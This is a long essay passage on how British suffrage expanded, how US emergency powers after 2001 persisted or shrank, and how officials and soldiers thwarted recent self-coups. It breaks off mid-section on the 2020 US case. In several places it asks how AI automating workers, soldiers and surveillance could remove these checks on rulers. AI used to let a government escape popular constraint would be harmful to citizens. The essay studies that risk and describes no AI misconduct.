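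The 1832 Act left most men without a vote. *How many people could vote in the UK after the 1832 Reform Act?* (Spychal, 2026) calculates that at most 16.6% of adult men were on the register at the 1847 election. The true share was probably nearer 15%, because some men could vote in several places. According to LSE, about 40% of men and all women still had no vote in parliamentary elections after the 1884 Act.

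Until the Ballot Act of 1872, voters had to declare their choice in public, so a landlord could evict a tenant who supported the wrong candidate. UK Parliament credits an 1883 Act with effectively ending serious corruption in elections.

### Fear of revolution

Why would rich men share power with people who might tax them? Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, answer that they were afraid of a revolution and that nobody would have trusted a smaller concession. In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. The poor are usually too disorganised to revolt, but occasionally they get the chance. The rich could then buy them off with money, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The vote is a more reliable promise, because it lets the majority set taxes from then on. Payments alone prevent a revolution only if

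D − β(1 − q)T ≥ R.

Here D is what a poor person would receive each year in a democracy, and R is what they would receive each year after a revolution. T is the most that the rich can pay each poor person in a year, q is the chance that there is a threat of revolution in any given year, and β is the weight that people put on next year compared with this one. If q is low, the poor can't expect many payments, so the rich have to extend the vote to them, but if threats are frequent, the poor can expect repeated payments and the rich can keep power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this is why Germany, which had a much stronger workers' movement than Britain, built a welfare state before it became a democracy.

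Some British evidence fits well with the view that leaders widened the vote to prevent unrest. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, told Parliament, "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow." In the 1850s, a calmer decade, Lord John Russell proposed several further reforms, but most MPs saw no need for them. The 1867 Act followed a slump and a riot in London's Hyde Park.

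The Chartists, a mass movement of workers, are harder to explain. They collected millions of signatures for universal male suffrage between 1838 and 1848, but Parliament rejected every petition. Perhaps MPs give way only to threats they think could succeed, but that makes the theory hard to test with individual cases, because its defenders can always say that a failed movement was not threatening enough.

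Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, devised a better test. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines across much of southern and eastern England. These "Swing riots" took place between two general elections, the second of which was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats won by the Whigs, who favoured reform, and their few Radical allies, allowing for earlier election results and for differences in local economies and voting rules.

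Each additional riot nearby was associated with a Whig share 0.47 percentage points higher. The average Whig share rose from 42.9% in 1830 to 56.6% in 1831, and Aidt and Franck calculate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. That is 38% of the increase, though they call it about half. The riots did not predict the results of the 1830 election, so they probably did not just happen in places that already supported the Whigs.

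This estimate could still be wrong if riots were more common in places that leaned towards the Tories, the party opposed to reform, for reasons missing from the data. Aidt and Franck therefore made another estimate using the walking time to each constituency from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began. The riots spread along the roads, so places closer to Sevenoaks had more of them, whatever the local politics. The result was 2.53 points per riot, about five times the earlier estimate. It is hard to take literally, because with an average of 9.5 riots per constituency it implies a gain of 24 points, far more than the Whigs made.

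The size of the effect matters because Aidt and Franck conclude that the Whigs would not have won a majority without the riots. On their smaller estimate, though, the Whigs would still have won about 51% of English seats. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the gap between the estimates arises because Aidt and Franck ignored how much the effect of riots varied. Saiegh rejects the claims that the riots got the reform passed and that fear of revolution moved the voters. The riots may well have helped the Whigs, but the evidence that they were decisive is weak. Aidt and Franck acknowledge that their study does not explain why Whig leaders wanted reform before the riots.

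Public pressure probably mattered more in May 1832, after the House of Lords had obstructed the bill and Grey had resigned. Reformers urged people to stop paying taxes and to exchange their banknotes for gold, which threatened the banks. In Birmingham, soldiers of the Scots Greys regiment wrote letters warning that they would not act against peaceful reformers. The king then promised to appoint enough new lords to pass the bill, and the Tories in the Lords gave way.

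### Better public services

Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, offer an explanation that requires no threat. Suppose a politician has £1,000 to spend on winning a town. If the town has 100 voters, he can offer each a favour worth £10. If it has 10,000, he can offer each only £0.10, and he would do better to promise a sewer, which benefits every voter however many there are. With a small electorate, politicians give favours mainly to the voters most likely to switch sides. The other voters help pay for these favours but still lack good sewers. If public works become valuable enough, most existing voters may therefore want a larger electorate.

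Russell made a similar argument in 1822, using MPs' votes on projects he considered wasteful. MPs from boroughs with fewer than 500 people had supported these projects by 19 votes to 1, while MPs from boroughs with more than 5,000 people had opposed them by 66 to 47.

The growth of cities made public works more valuable. Bradford's population rose by 78% in the 1820s, and life expectancy in large provincial cities was only 29 years in the 1830s. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and the rich could catch it too. Local government's share of public spending grew from 17% in 1790 to 41% in 1890, and much of the increase went to sewers, clean water and paved roads.

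Spending on the poor fell over the same period, from a peak of 2% of national output in 1820 to less than 1% for most of the rest of the century. In 1834 Parliament gave wealthy property owners up to six votes each in elections for the boards that controlled poor relief. This counts against Acemoglu and Robinson's argument that the vote was a promise of redistribution, since the redistribution came mostly after 1900.

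The timing is also a problem for Lizzeri and Persico. Some historians date the surge in public health spending to the years after 1867. They think the shopkeepers who dominated many town councils before then blocked it to save money. The desire for better services therefore explains the second Reform Act better than the first. Lizzeri and Persico think the threat of revolution mattered too, and they do not claim that their theory is complete.

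### Party rivalry and organised workers

Competition between the parties clearly affected the 1867 Act. The Liberals, successors to the Whigs, had proposed a moderate reform in 1866, but the Conservatives and some rebel Liberals defeated it. The Conservatives then formed a government without a majority. Their leader in the Commons, Benjamin Disraeli, first proposed an even smaller reform, then accepted a much larger one to get a bill passed. One interpretation is that he expected the new voters to be grateful.

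If so, he was soon disappointed, since the Conservatives lost the election of 1868. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that winning votes was the aim. The Act increased the electorate by 145% in the boroughs but only 45% in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest. They think both parties had come to see reform as inevitable and each wanted to write the law itself.

Organised workers helped to make reform seem inevitable. The Swing rioters had no national organisation, but by the 1860s reformers had the Reform League, which many trade unionists supported. When the police shut the League out of Hyde Park in July 1866, the crowd tore down the railings. The League met there again in May 1867 despite a government ban, and the authorities did not try to stop it. UK Parliament also credits the Chartists with influencing the 1867 Act, almost twenty years after their last great demonstration.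 Protest probably forced Parliament to pass some reform, but party rivalry explains why it was so large.

### Would these reasons survive automation?

A government with decisive AI superiority might need far fewer workers and soldiers, and some of these reasons for sharing power would then disappear.

Employers' need for workers is central to only one of these explanations. Lizzeri and Persico suggest that industry needed more skilled labour in the second half of the nineteenth century, which gave factory owners a reason to support public schools and an electorate that would vote for such schools. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900. Owners of fully automated factories would not have this reason. Trade unions would also lose the power to strike, although crowds, not strikes, put pressure on the government in 1866 and 1867.

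Fear of revolution depends on whether a government can suppress a revolt. If automated police and soldiers made a successful revolt impossible, R in Acemoglu and Robinson's formula would fall to zero, and the rich would not need to concede anything. Their model assumes that nobody can take the vote away once the poor have it, so it may explain how people win the vote, but it can't be used to predict whether they would keep it if their rulers no longer feared them.

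Party rivalry and the wish for better services depend least on workers. Politicians could still look for new supporters, and citizens could still prefer a clean water supply to favours for somebody else. But both work only while elections decide who governs, so they could help keep a democracy healthy but would be little use against a leader who had stopped holding fair elections.

### How far does the British case carry over?

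Britain was dominant, but other countries could still challenge it. France, Russia and later Germany had much larger armies, and in 1859 fear of a French invasion led tens of thousands of men to join volunteer rifle corps. Britain was also losing its industrial lead to the United States by the time most new voters gained the vote. The 1832 Act, which came when Britain's lead was more secure, added the fewest voters.

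British power also depended mainly on warships, which were of little use against crowds in Birmingham or Hyde Park. The army was small, and much of it was overseas. A lead in AI would be easier to use at home, because similar systems could guide weapons abroad and watch or police citizens.

The British government also relied on its people to volunteer for the army, work in industry and pay taxes. In 1816 ministers wanted to keep the income tax that had helped pay for the war against Napoleon, but the Commons voted to abolish it. This supports the hopeful view that a government without a dangerous enemy has a weaker case for taking more power. But MPs could limit the government this way only because it needed taxpayers' money.

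The largest extension of the vote came in February 1918, during a war that required millions of soldiers. It increased the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million, adding several times as many voters as the three nineteenth-century Acts combined. So Britain's century of dominance explains only part of its move to democracy, and the need for a mass army may explain much of the rest.

The people Britain dominated did not share equally in its growing freedom. In 1847 at most 7.5% of Irish men could vote, compared with 20.8% of English men, and Indians had no vote in the Parliament that ruled them.

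Parliament became more representative over several decades in which Britain had no equal at sea, so dominance does not by itself destroy liberty at home. But the government still needed soldiers to put down protests, taxpayers to fund it and workers to run the factories. We cannot know what Parliament would have done if the government had not needed them.

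## Did American executive power shrink again after the emergency of 2001?

In 1816, after Napoleon's defeat, British MPs refused to keep a wartime tax. If democracies always took back emergency powers like this, a government that gained a lot of power during an AI race might give it up after winning. The best-documented recent test is the United States since the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, when no other country was close to matching American power.

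In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economist Robert Higgs argued that the powers a government gains in an emergency tend to shrink afterwards, but not to their old level, a pattern known as the ratchet effect. Because governments were growing anyway, Higgs compared the government after a crisis with what it would have been without one. He thought the powers don't shrink all the way back partly because new agencies, and the businesses that benefit from them, fight attempts to close the agencies. Courts and voters also get used to the government doing new things, so a later president can cite the precedent even if the original power has gone.

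### Earlier wars

During the Civil War, Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus and the army tried civilians in military courts. The Supreme Court ruled in 1866 that the army could not try civilians where ordinary courts were open, and the wartime income tax expired in 1872. But federal spending rose from $63 million in 1860 and never fell below $230 million after the war, largely because of interest on the war debt and veterans' pensions.

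After the First World War, the government gave the railways back to their owners, and Congress repealed the Sedition Act, which had been used to imprison critics of the war. But Congress kept the Trading with the Enemy Act, a 1917 law for controlling commerce with Germany and its allies. In 1933, Franklin Roosevelt used that law to close every bank in the United States.

Most price controls and rationing ended within two years of the Second World War, and the armed forces shrank from 12 million people to about 1.5 million. But employers still deduct income tax from wages, as Congress first required in 1943. As the Cold War began, Congress expanded executive power again by creating the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) in 1947 and bringing back conscription in 1948.

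Higgs's theory fits these wars fairly well. Controls that people felt every day ended quickly, while taxes and little-noticed laws tended to stay. But the theory is hard to test precisely because nobody knows how fast the government would have grown in peacetime.

### The reforms of the 1970s

Congress made its most deliberate cuts to presidential power in the middle of the Cold War, after the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to tell Congress within 48 hours. The president must then withdraw them within 60 days unless Congress agrees to the operation (Bomboy, 2026).

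In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee under Frank Church found that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained copies of millions of Americans' telegrams, and that the CIA had opened their letters. It also found that the FBI had sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion that he kill himself. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978, which required the government to get an order from a secret court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence.

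Another Senate inquiry found that the country had officially been in a state of emergency since 1933, which gave presidents extra powers under about 470 laws. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended those powers and made any new emergency expire after a year unless the president renewed it. Congress could also end an emergency by a simple majority vote in each house.

In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not overrule a president without passing a law, which he can veto. Congress therefore lost the power to end an emergency by majority vote alone, and ending one against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019, both houses voted to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the emergency continued.

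The reforms show that a democracy can reverse emergency powers while it still has a dangerous rival. Scandal mattered more than peace.

### The decade without a rival

After the Soviet Union collapsed in December 1991, the United States was far stronger than any other country, a situation called unipolarity. This makes the 1990s the closest modern case of a democracy that lost its main rival.

The parts of the government that had grown because of the Soviet threat did shrink. Defence spending fell from about 5% of national output in 1990 to 3% in 2000. Active-duty military personnel fell from 2 million to 1.4 million, and the intelligence agencies lost nearly a quarter of their staff.

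The president's legal powers hardly shrank. In 1999 Bill Clinton bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, well past the 60-day limit, although the House of Representatives had split 213–213 on whether to support the air war. Congress could still stop a president by using its control of money. According to testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives (2021), conditions on funding forced a change of mission in Somalia in 1993, as they had in Lebanon ten years earlier.

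Surveillance grew modestly. The FISA court approved about 600 orders in 1991 and 1,000 in 2000, and a 1994 law made telephone companies build networks that the police could tap. But the Clinton administration failed to get companies to adopt an encryption chip whose keys the government would have held.

The 1990s give some support to the hopeful view that a country with no equal in power can be freer. The United States cut its army by almost a third, and the House impeached a president. This evidence is limited because the period lasted less than ten years and the government depended on its workers, officials and taxpayers throughout.

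### What Congress granted in 2001

Three days after the attacks, Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF) by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House. It let the president use force against anyone he determined had planned, committed or aided the attacks, or had sheltered those who did.

Even then, Congress refused some of what George W. Bush's administration wanted in the Authorization for Use of Military Force (AUMF). The first draft would have let Bush use force to prevent any future terrorism against the United States, according to *After the AUMF* (Vladeck and Daskal 2013). Minutes before the Senate voted, officials also asked for authority to use force inside the United States. Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, said in an account quoted by the Cato Institute that he refused because the president could have used this power against American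 citizens. But the AUMF had no expiry date, which mattered more in the long run than either refusal.

The Patriot Act followed in October, passing the House by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. It made it easier for investigators to obtain business records and to share intelligence with prosecutors. It also let the FBI use national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval, more widely. The FBI made about 8,500 such requests in 2000 and 39,000 in 2003. Congress had set 16 of the Act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent.

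### Secret surveillance

Bush took some powers without asking Congress. In October 2001 he secretly authorised the NSA to intercept calls and emails between the United States and other countries without the court orders that FISA required. Senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over part of the programme in 2004, and Bush changed it. *The New York Times* disclosed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for a year at the government's request.

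Congress then legalised much of what Bush had done. Section 702, which it added to FISA in 2008, lets the NSA collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. A court approves the general rules each year, but not the individual targets. Congress also gave the telephone companies that had helped Bush immunity from lawsuits.

Meanwhile, the NSA was collecting the numbers, times and lengths of a large share of telephone calls in the United States, but not what people said. From 2006, the FISA court secretly approved this under a Patriot Act provision about records "relevant" to an investigation. The judges heard only the government's side. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists one of the court's orders.

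The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, had access to classified material and examined the cases that officials presented as successes. In January 2014 it reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone records made a concrete difference to an investigation, and none in which they directly helped to discover an unknown plot or stop an attack. The best case was that of a taxi driver in San Diego who had sent about $8,500 to a Somali armed group. He was not planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him without the records.

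The board voted 3–2 to recommend ending the programme. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the Patriot Act had never authorised it, and in June Congress banned bulk collection. Under the system that replaced it, telephone companies kept the records and the NSA asked for particular ones. The new system cost about $100 million over four years and led to one significant investigation. The NSA gave it up in 2019, and the legal authority for it expired in 2020.

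Congress therefore ended a useless programme, but only after about 14 years. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, leaving too few for it to issue formal reports.

### Detention and interrogation

Bush also claimed the power to hold "enemy combatants" without trial, most of them at the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba. Bomboy describes how the Supreme Court limited this power in several rulings. In 2004 it ruled that an American citizen held as an enemy combatant must have a chance to contest that status before a neutral judge or official. In 2006 it ruled by 5 to 3 that Bush's military tribunals broke American military law and the Geneva Conventions. Congress then authorised new tribunals and barred the prisoners from challenging their detention in ordinary courts, but in 2008 the Court struck down that bar.

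Most prisoners left Guantánamo because presidents chose to release or transfer them. Of the more than 800 people held there, 15 remain, according to Lawfare's *25th Anniversary of 9/11*, a series of essays by national security lawyers and former officials. No court has tried any of the 15 for the attacks. Friedman and Hansen (2026), in *Twenty-Five Years After 9/11*, blame the lack of trials on the government's torture of the suspects.

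The CIA held at least 119 people in secret prisons and used methods such as waterboarding and prolonged sleep deprivation on some of them. After journalists exposed the abuse of prisoners in Iraq and then the secret prisons, Congress tightened the ban on torture in 2005. Bush signed the law but added a statement claiming that he could override it as commander-in-chief. Barack Obama ended the CIA's programme in January 2009, and in 2015 Congress limited all interrogators to the methods in the army's manual.

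Torture was reversed more completely than any other post-2001 power, but prosecutors charged nobody for using the methods that government lawyers had approved. A future president might reasonably conclude that ordering torture carries little personal risk.

### The stretched authorisation

The AUMF covered those responsible for the 2001 attacks, which in practice meant al-Qaeda and the Taliban. Daskal and Vladeck (2014) stress that Congress had "pointedly refused" to declare war on terrorism in general. Bush and Obama nevertheless applied the AUMF to "associated forces", armed groups that had joined al-Qaeda's fight. In 2014 Obama applied it to the Islamic State, which had not existed under that name in 2001 and had recently split from al-Qaeda. His lawyers argued that the group was the same organisation as al-Qaeda's former branch in Iraq.

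A Brown University study that Bomboy cites found that presidents had used the AUMF to justify operations in at least 22 countries by 2021. More recently, the government has relied on it for strikes on the Islamic State in Nigeria. The AUMF's wording has not changed since 2001, but Dixon (2026) argues in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* that successive presidents have stretched it beyond any reasonable reading.

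Congress has repealed less important authorisations. In September 2025 the House voted 261–167 to repeal the 1991 and 2002 authorisations for war against Iraq, with 49 Republicans joining every Democrat, as Common Dreams reported. The repeal became law in December, 14 years after most American troops left Iraq.

Repealing the 2001 law might change less than its critics hope. In *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF* (2026), Jack Goldsmith, a senior Justice Department lawyer under Bush, gives four reasons why the law has lost importance. The government holds few terrorism suspects, some of the threats have faded, Congress has quietly supported the campaign in other ways, and presidents have developed theories under which the Constitution already lets them use force on their own authority.

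Those theories constrain a president less than the AUMF does, because he does not have to connect the target to the 2001 attacks. Trump has not cited the AUMF for the war with Iran. Jeh Johnson was the Pentagon's top lawyer and secretary of homeland security under Obama. In an interview with Jack Goldsmith, *Jeh Johnson on Presidential War Powers and Congressional Retreat*, he describes how Congress has retreated from decisions about war and treats Iran as a current example.

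### Congress fails to renew Section 702

Section 702 was due to expire in April 2026. Many members of both parties objected that it also collects Americans' messages to foreigners, and that the FBI can search those messages by an American's name without a warrant. A FISA court opinion released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had improperly searched for people arrested at racial justice protests in 2020, and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The FBI tightened its rules, and its searches for Americans fell from about 119,000 in 2022 to 57,000 in 2023. In 2024 the House rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote.

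In April 2026, Republican leaders could not pass either a five-year renewal of the surveillance law or the 18-month renewal that Trump had demanded, so Congress extended the law for ten days (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days*, 2026). The House then voted 235 to 191 for a three-year renewal with heavier penalties for abuse, but the Senate did not adopt it, and Congress extended the law for another 45 days.

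In early June, seven Republicans joined the Democrats in the Senate to defeat a vote to advance a further extension. Trump had by then chosen an ally, Bill Pulte, as acting director of national intelligence, and CBS News reported in *House to take up last-minute extension of key FISA spy power* (2026) that the uproar over him could stop the bill from passing. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218. The bill needed two thirds of the vote, but only seven Democrats supported it and 19 Republicans opposed it, according to *House Rejects Bill To Renew Warrantless Spy Powers* (DeCamp, 2026). The House went into recess with the law due to expire the next day.

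Congress let Section 702 expire even though the government said that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relied on it. But McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explains that the NSA could keep collecting until the court's current yearly approval ran out, and that companies would still have to cooperate. An expiry date is a weaker check than it appears if Congress has months afterwards to restore the power.

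The national emergency that Bush declared on 14 September 2001 expires unless the president renews it each year, which he can do without Congress. Every president since has renewed it. Trump did so again in September 2026, for the 25th year in a row by Zhang's count (*Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*, 2026). His stated reason was that "the terrorist threat continues". The 1976 reform was meant to prevent permanent emergencies, but presidents have turned the yearly renewal into a formality.

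| Power | Who checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Force under the 2001 AUMF | Congress refused wider wording at the start | Kept and extended to new groups |
| Force against Iraq | Congress | Ended in 2025 |
| Patriot Act searches | Congress, through expiry dates | Mostly kept |
| Wiretapping without court orders | Justice Department officials, then the press | Replaced by Section 702 |
| Section 702 | FISA court and Congress | Narrowed, then not renewed by its June 2026 deadline |
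| Bulk telephone records | Snowden, the oversight board, an appeals court and Congress | Ended in 2015 |
| Detention without a hearing | Supreme Court | Narrowed |
| CIA torture | Press, Congress and Obama | Ended |
| 2001 national emergency | No effective check | Kept |

### Did the system correct itself?

Jack Goldsmith gave the most developed version of the optimistic reading in *Power and Constraint* (2012). He argued that courts, journalists, Congress, campaigners and the government's own lawyers had examined Bush's policies more closely than those of any earlier wartime president. Obama kept many of these policies, but only after these groups had changed them and, in Goldsmith's view, made them legitimate.

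Executive power did shrink again where the abuses were worst. The government no longer runs secret prisons or collects everyone's telephone records, and prisoners at Guantánamo can go to court. But Higgs would expect most of these powers to shrink, so what matters for his theory is what remained. Often it was a legal version of something a president had first done illegally, and Section 702 is the clearest example. Exposure made the surveillance more accountable but also led to a firmer legal basis for it.

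Assessments written for the 25th anniversary of the attacks are mostly gloomier than Goldsmith was in 2012. The introduction to Lawfare's series says that expanded law enforcement powers have largely outlasted the threats that prompted them and that governments now use them for other purposes. In City Journal's *The Emergency Presidency at Twenty-Five*, the conservative former judge Michael McConnell says the attacks began an era of ever-growing executive power. The Center for Constitutional Rights (2026), a left-wing legal group that represented Guantánamo prisoners, accuses the government of using counterterrorism to crush dissent. These writers disagree about much else, which makes their agreement that executive power has grown more persuasive.

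Many of them point to immigration. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in 2002 to prevent terrorism and put most immigration enforcement inside it. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that one of the department's agencies, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, is now the best-funded federal law enforcement agency and central to Trump's mass deportations. In Lawfare's series, Chinmayi Sharma describes how data-sharing systems built for security after 2001 became the basis of automated immigration enforcement. A report by Elizabeth Beavers, summarised in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, identifies five legal tools from the war on terror that the government now uses against migrants.

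This is evidence that powers outlast their purpose, but it does not prove that the attacks caused the deportations. The United States had immigration police long before 2001, and a president who campaigned on mass deportation would have expanded them anyway. The FBI's searches for protesters and political donors are a better example of a foreign intelligence power used against people at home. Courts and Congress responded to those abuses, but only years later.

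The journalist Charlie Savage argues in *On the 25th Anniversary of 9/11* that Trump's claims of presidential power build on precedents that Bush and his vice-president, Dick Cheney, set after the attacks. Cheney had wanted to restore the presidency's power since the reforms of the 1970s, so the emergency gave him an opportunity more than a motive. Some of the later growth also had other causes, such as the Supreme Court's rulings on presidential immunity and the dismissal of agency heads, which did not depend on terrorism.

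On balance, the years since 2001 fit the ratchet effect better than full correction. Congress and the courts removed some of the most abusive powers, but presidents have more freedom to start military operations, and more information about the people they govern, than they had in 2000.

### Expansion without a rival state

Nineteen hijackers set off this expansion. The United States was the only superpower and no foreign state could have conquered it, yet its defence spending rose from 3% of national output to more than 4.5% by 2010. A country with decisive AI superiority could face a similar emergency.

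The timing also weakens the idea that a foreign rival determines how much power a president has. Congress cut presidential power during the Cold War, largely left it alone in the 1990s, and expanded it when the country was at its strongest. Fear and scandal explain these changes better than the balance of power does.

The scandals became public because people inside the government exposed them. A soldier reported the photographs of abused prisoners in Iraq, and officials told reporters about the wiretapping. Snowden could copy the NSA's documents because he was one of its system administrators, who needed wide access to keep its computers running. In August 2013, two months after his disclosures, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, said it planned to cut its system administrators by about 90% and automate much of their work.

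## How have officials and soldiers stopped leaders from seizing power?

Officials and soldiers can expose a leader's abuses and refuse to carry out unlawful orders. Since 2020, such refusals have helped defeat attempts by presidents of the United States, Brazil, Peru and South Korea to seize power or stay in office. But most elected leaders who attempt a self-coup succeed.

### Why a leader needs others to obey

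A president cannot surround a parliament or throw out an election result alone. He needs soldiers to follow his orders and officials to sign his documents. Each of them has to decide whether to obey without being sure what the others will do.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what the other officers are doing but has to guess what that will be. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that Singh rejects the idea that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or an election, which the more popular side wins. Officers' reliance on guesses is why plotters so often seize a broadcasting station. If the plotters sound as though they have already won, officers may obey them, which makes the coup succeed.

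Officers guess carefully because, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes, choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous. A simple calculation shows what matters to them. Suppose that an officer who obeys loses C if the seizure of power fails, perhaps by going to prison, and that one who refuses loses D if it succeeds. If the officer thinks the chance of success is p, obeying is the safer choice when

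p > C / (C + D).

If officers would lose as much by joining a failed seizure as by refusing to join a successful one, they obey once success looks more likely than failure. If they would lose three times as much by joining a failed one, they obey only once success looks more than 75% likely. Some officers also think obeying would be wrong. If this matters more to them than what they would lose by refusing to join a successful seizure, they refuse even when they are certain the leader will win.

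A sitting president who tries to seize power starts with an advantage, because soldiers are used to obeying him and expect their colleagues to obey him too. Rank helps other plotters in the same way. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021), in *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, found that coups led by the most senior officers succeed much more often than coups from the lower and middle ranks.

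### South Korea, December 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol had prepared for martial law by putting men from his old high school in charge of important parts of the military, the police and the intelligence service. The research institute GIGA (2025) reports that planning began as early as March 2024 and that the commanders of the chosen units met in secret several times that year. On the night of 3 December, special forces were to take over the National Assembly and the election commission. Military intelligence units were to arrest election officials and leading opposition politicians. The martial law decree banned all political activity, including the Assembly's (quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*).

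The troops easily took the election commission's buildings but reached the Assembly too late. A colonel in the command that guards Seoul's airspace held up the special forces' helicopters for more than half an hour because nobody would tell him what the flights were for. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed from his phone as he hurried to the Assembly and asked citizens to come and defend it. Crowds blocked the soldiers outside, and staff barricaded the doors inside.

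Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, later testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag out the people in the chamber. His men had broken windows to get into the building, but Kwak did not carry out this order. A deputy head of the intelligence service testified that he ignored a request to help find the politicians on an arrest list. The members who had reached the chamber voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. According to Asia Times, 18 of them belonged to Yoon's party.

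Many others did what Yoon wanted, both that night and afterwards. His party boycotted the first impeachment vote, as Lee and Yang describe in *South Korea shook a presidential power grab*, and the Assembly impeached him in a second vote a week later. In January, his bodyguards stopped investigators from arresting him, and the investigators only took him into custody on their second attempt. The Constitutional Court removed him from office on 4 April 2025.

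The criminal courts have punished Yoon severely. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection, and he appealed. A separate seven-year sentence, partly for using his bodyguards to resist arrest, became final in July, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. On 4 December 2026 an appeals court cut another sentence from 30 years to 23, for sending drones into North Korea before he declared martial law. The court found that he had wanted to provoke an attack that would give him an excuse to declare it, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

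The drone unit had flown those missions. Soldiers have much less reason to refuse an order that looks like an ordinary military operation than an order to drag legislators out of a chamber, and they may not know what the operation is for.

Analysts disagree about how close Yoon came to succeeding. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* argues that democracy barely survived, and GIGA thinks a less amateurish plan might have worked, since a significant part of the force complied. Few soldiers openly refused orders, but many were slow to carry them out. This delay hurt Yoon because the Assembly could cancel martial law as soon as enough members arrived.

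### Brazil, 2022 and 2023

Jair Bolsonaro lost Brazil's presidential election to Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in October 2022. In December he showed the heads of the armed forces a draft decree that would have put the electoral court under emergency powers and reopened the result. He needed the support of all three services, or at least of the army, which is by far the largest.

The navy's commander, Almir Garnier, offered his forces, but the army's commander, Marco Antônio Freire Gomes, and the air force's commander, Carlos Baptista Júnior, refused. Freire Gomes testified that he had warned Bolsonaro of possible legal consequences. Baptista Júnior told the police that Freire Gomes had spoken of arresting the president, though Freire Gomes played this down. Bolsonaro never signed the decree.

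On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula took office, thousands of Bolsonaro's supporters broke into the Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace. Many hoped the army would step in and remove Lula. The army did not, but its new commander kept the police from clearing the protesters' camp outside army headquarters that night, and Lula dismissed him two weeks later.

In September 2025, a panel of the Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro of plotting a coup and sentenced him to 27 years. Garnier received 24 years, while Freire Gomes and Baptista Júnior appeared as witnesses. The case clearly showed officers that those who join a failed plot fare worse than those who refuse.

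Politicians have since made the lesson less clear by lowering C in the officer's calculation. In May 2026, Congress passed a law that changes how courts calculate sentences for such crimes, and on 6 December a majority of the Supreme Court voted to uphold it. Bolsonaro is serving his sentence at home, and The Straits Times' *Majority of Brazil's top court backs law* (2026) reports that nobody yet knows how much shorter it will be.

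### Peru, December 2022

Pedro Castillo's attempt to seize power lasted about two hours. On 7 December 2022, with Congress due to vote that afternoon on whether to remove him, he announced on television that he was dissolving it, would rule by decree and would reorganise the courts. The head of the police later testified that Castillo had phoned and ordered him to close Congress and detain the attorney general.

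Castillo does not seem to have secured the commanders' support beforehand. His ministers began to resign almost at once, which showed everyone else that he was losing. The armed forces and police then jointly announced that the constitution did not allow him to dissolve Congress in these circumstances and that they would not support him if he did. Congress removed him by 101 votes to 6. His police escort arrested him on his way to the Mexican embassy. In November 2025, a court sentenced him to more than 11 years in prison for conspiring to commit rebellion.

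Alberto Fujimori shut down Peru's Congress in 1992 with the army's support. Some officers planned a coup to restore democracy, but the government arrested them that November before they could act. Their difficulty fits the model in *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* (Little 2017), in which officers rebel only if they expect others to join them. Once a government has survived a challenge, they may stop expecting that, however unhappy they are. Refusing to cooperate is therefore much more effective in the first hours of a seizure than months later.

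The Peruvian forces' respect for the constitution also had limits. In the weeks after Castillo's removal, soldiers and police killed dozens of people during protests against the new government.

### The United States, November 2020 to January 2021

*The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) describes how Donald Trump asked officials at several levels to change or discredit the result after he lost the 2020 election. He needed their signatures more than military force. He said he was correcting fraud, but courts rejected the fraud claims dozens of times.

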